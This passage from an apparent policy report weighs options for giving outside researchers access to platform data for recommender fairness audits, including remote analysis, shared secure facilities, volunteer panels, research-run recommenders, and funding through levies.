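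The data would also have limited a provider-side audit. Each record described only the top post in a user's feed for one session, according to OpenDP, which supplied the privacy software. In the ten-post example at the start, the top post gets only 22 percent of the total exposure.

The pilot shows that a platform can let outsiders analyse sensitive records without handing them over. It provides less evidence that outsiders can work independently, because the platforms could refuse any question and LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budget. All four people who wrote the project's technical report are also listed as OpenMined staff in Wagh and colleagues' paper, so the makers of the software largely evaluated it themselves. Beers and Toner recommend a law that would require companies to accept important projects they would rather decline.

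### Shared secure environments

Platforms can also send data to a secure processing environment that many researchers share. This would help most with the sensitive data available under the Digital Services Act, since most researchers in the Irish regulator's survey had no such environment.

Some shared infrastructure already exists. The University of Michigan's Social Media Archive provides access to public and private datasets, mainly for academic researchers. Junkipedia, run by the US National Conference on Citizenship, collects current posts from several platforms and is open to a wider range of users. The German institute GESIS and Princeton University are developing other facilities.

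Scott and colleagues estimate that a facility for the global research community would probably need tens of millions of dollars a year, guaranteed for three to five years. Even at $20 million a year, three years would cost $60 million. That is a large sum for research on platforms, but $20 million a year is less than half of what the European Commission spent on supervising the largest platforms and related tasks in 2025.

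The experts at the meetings considered a central store of personal data less risky than leaving every research team to protect its own copy, even though a single breach of a central store could expose more people. Scott and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a central body sets the rules for access and each project stores its own data.

The UK is considering a public body to manage access. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* describes several forms an intermediary could take. In one, the platform keeps the data and the intermediary arranges secure access. In June, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026) called for a secure repository of the most urgently needed data and for funding to help researchers use it. It reported little visible progress since Ofcom's report the previous summer.

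The taskforce's final report, published in September, recommended creating the intermediary in stages, starting with its legal basis and governance. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, wrote that funding and technical design were still undecided and that a government consultation was still to come. British auditors therefore cannot count on having the intermediary soon.

### Standing panels of volunteers

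A standing panel recruits volunteers once and uses their data for many studies. The US National Internet Observatory, based at Northeastern University, asks people to install software that records what they see online, and lets approved researchers analyse the results. The Australian Internet Observatory offers researchers shared tools for similar work. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* describes the UK's Smart Data Donation Service as one of six data services that make up the publicly funded programme behind the taskforce.

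If ten teams each recruited the 16,300 donors needed to detect the small gap in the earlier examples, they would pay $3.3 million in total. Recruiting one panel for all ten to share would cost $330,000. If half the donors left each year, replacing them would add about $163,000 annually, and any payments to those who stayed would be extra.

Existing health studies could provide some of the volunteers. Researchers at Born in Bradford, a long-running programme in northern England, ask children how much time they spend online but cannot see what they watch. In the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's June report, the Bradford researcher Megan Wood argues that easier data donation would show which children are most at risk. An auditor could use the same approach to study fairness, because a health study may already have data on its participants' ethnicity and family background, which platforms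 often lack.

Cryptography could make donating data less intrusive. Suppose a volunteer has seen 12 job advertisements. An app splits this number into 5, 30 and −23 and sends each part to a different computer. Each computer adds up the parts it receives from everyone, and the sum of the three totals is the number of advertisements the whole group saw. The parts held by any one computer don't reveal an individual's number. Wagh and colleagues used a similar method to average sleep scores across a network of 1,000 simulated participants in about 59 seconds.

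Researchers who receive only totals can't inspect individual records for errors. Zannettou and colleagues, for example, could not have caught the duplicate donations in their data from totals alone. A panel would therefore need to check who its members are before accepting their data.

### Recommenders run by researchers

Researchers can avoid the problem of access by running a recommender themselves. POPROX, a project by several US universities, emails news stories to volunteer subscribers each day and lets outside research teams choose how to rank the stories. The researchers can see every relevance score, record what subscribers click, and show different rankings to randomly assigned groups.

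Such a service can test remedies that offline experiments cannot. For instance, a team could give local or minority news outlets more exposure and measure whether readers click less or leave. If the team split 1,000 subscribers evenly between two rankings and showed each subscriber 200 stories, it could detect a difference between click rates of 10 and 11.3 percent, assuming the same correlation of 0.05 as before.

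The results would come from a small news service whose subscribers chose to take part in research, so they could not show whether TikTok or LinkedIn is unfair. If a fairer ranking worked there, that would weaken a company's claim that fairer ranking is impractical.

### Public computing

The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computing, datasets and AI models from public agencies and companies. OpenMined and other organisations have worked with it. Computing is the least valuable of these resources for fairness audits, because most universities can already afford to re-score candidate posts.

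Public computing would help more with larger jobs, such as scoring a whole catalogue or retraining a model. But an auditor can't begin either job without the company's model or training records, so public computing would be most useful inside a secure environment that already holds them.

The table shows how each proposal would affect the four costs of an audit.

| Proposal | Data | Computing | Staff time | Legal risk |
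|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query interface | Supplies relevance scores, but not people's demographics | Platform provides it | Auditor still recruits volunteers | Low if a law authorises the queries |
| Remote analysis | Supplies records that the platform selects | Platform provides it | Approval and repeated attempts take time | Lower, since researchers never hold the data |
| Shared secure environment | Stores data but may not obtain them | Facility provides it | Saves each team from building its own | Lower, with shared contracts and security |
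| Standing panel | Supplies what volunteers saw | Little needed | Saves repeated recruitment | Platforms may still object |
| Research-run recommender | Supplies full records of its own users | Little needed | Saves each team from building a service | Low |
| Public computing | Usually no platform data | Programme provides it | Saves little | No change |

### Who should pay

Public grants suit panels and research-run recommenders, because the funder has no commercial interest in the results. But grants usually end after a few years, while a panel has to keep replacing members and updating its software. Scott and colleagues found no long-term funding to connect and expand the existing facilities. They suggest that private foundations pay for early trials and governments take over the long-term costs.

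A levy on platforms could provide a steadier income. An extra €20 million for research infrastructure would raise the European Commission's 2025 supervisory fees by 36 percent, but would be less than 0.02 percent of the profits of the companies that paid them. The companies would probably challenge the levy in court, as they have the existing fee.

In October 2024, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government consider a levy to support news media, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Lawmakers Recommend Tax on Big Tech to Support Media* (2024). The Australian Parliament's *List of recommendations* shows that the committee also wanted mandatory data access for researchers and public interest groups, and audits by regulators. A government that adopted both the levy and these measures could spend part of the levy on audits.

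Platform donations are quicker to arrange because they need no new law. Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the Christchurch Call's research, according to OpenMined. That is useful for a pilot but is at most 2.5% of the annual budget of the shared facility that Scott and colleagues propose. Microsoft also owns one of the two platforms in the pilot, and a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome result.

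User fees exclude the auditors with the least money. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, from the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, estimates costs of $72,500 under the prices X introduced in 2026. At the March rate, that would buy 14.5 million posts, which would take more than seven months to collect under a limit of 2 million a month. A public facility could charge much less, but even a modest fee might deter a campaign group that needs the data only once.

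A levy seems the best way to pay for the large, permanent costs, provided that a body independent of both platforms and ministers decides how to spend it. Legal protection would cost far less. Scott and colleagues estimate that a fund to defend researchers against lawsuits, together with work on legal safe harbours, would cost $75,000 to $200,000. Research projects could each pay part of their grants into the fund, as with insurance. One long lawsuit could exhaust a fund of that size, so the fund would work best alongside a change in the law.

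### New gatekeepers and old data

The operators of a shared facility have to decide who may use it, and they may favour the universities that already have access. Boutopoulou warns that larger universities have legal and technical specialists whom charities and independent researchers lack, and that a right to data has limited value if only a few well-resourced researchers can use it. Even university researchers can easily be shut out, as happened to the Dutch team whose application failed on its paperwork.

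A facility's choice of data can also limit which questions people can study there. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* proposes access to "high-influence" public data, the small share of public platform data that most affects civic life. This limit sensibly protects ordinary users' privacy, but a provider-side audit also needs posts that hardly anyone saw, because the system may have treated those posts unfairly.

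These are reasons to design the rules carefully, not to leave decisions with the platforms, which are already gatekeepers and have more to lose from an audit. A public intermediary could publish its reasons for refusing requests, offer an appeal and have legal backing. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a UK court recently rejected the three companies' challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation, as they had failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome.

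Having several facilities would give rejected applicants another option and protect research if one closed. The experts Scott and colleagues consulted wanted this kind of backup but doubted that funders could pay for several competing systems.

Shared data can also go out of date. An archive of the 2020 US election cannot show how Facebook ranks posts now, and a panel's software may stop working when a platform redesigns its app. The private query interface would avoid much of this problem because it would test the model the platform was using that day. But an auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, paying for volunteers and privacy protection each time.
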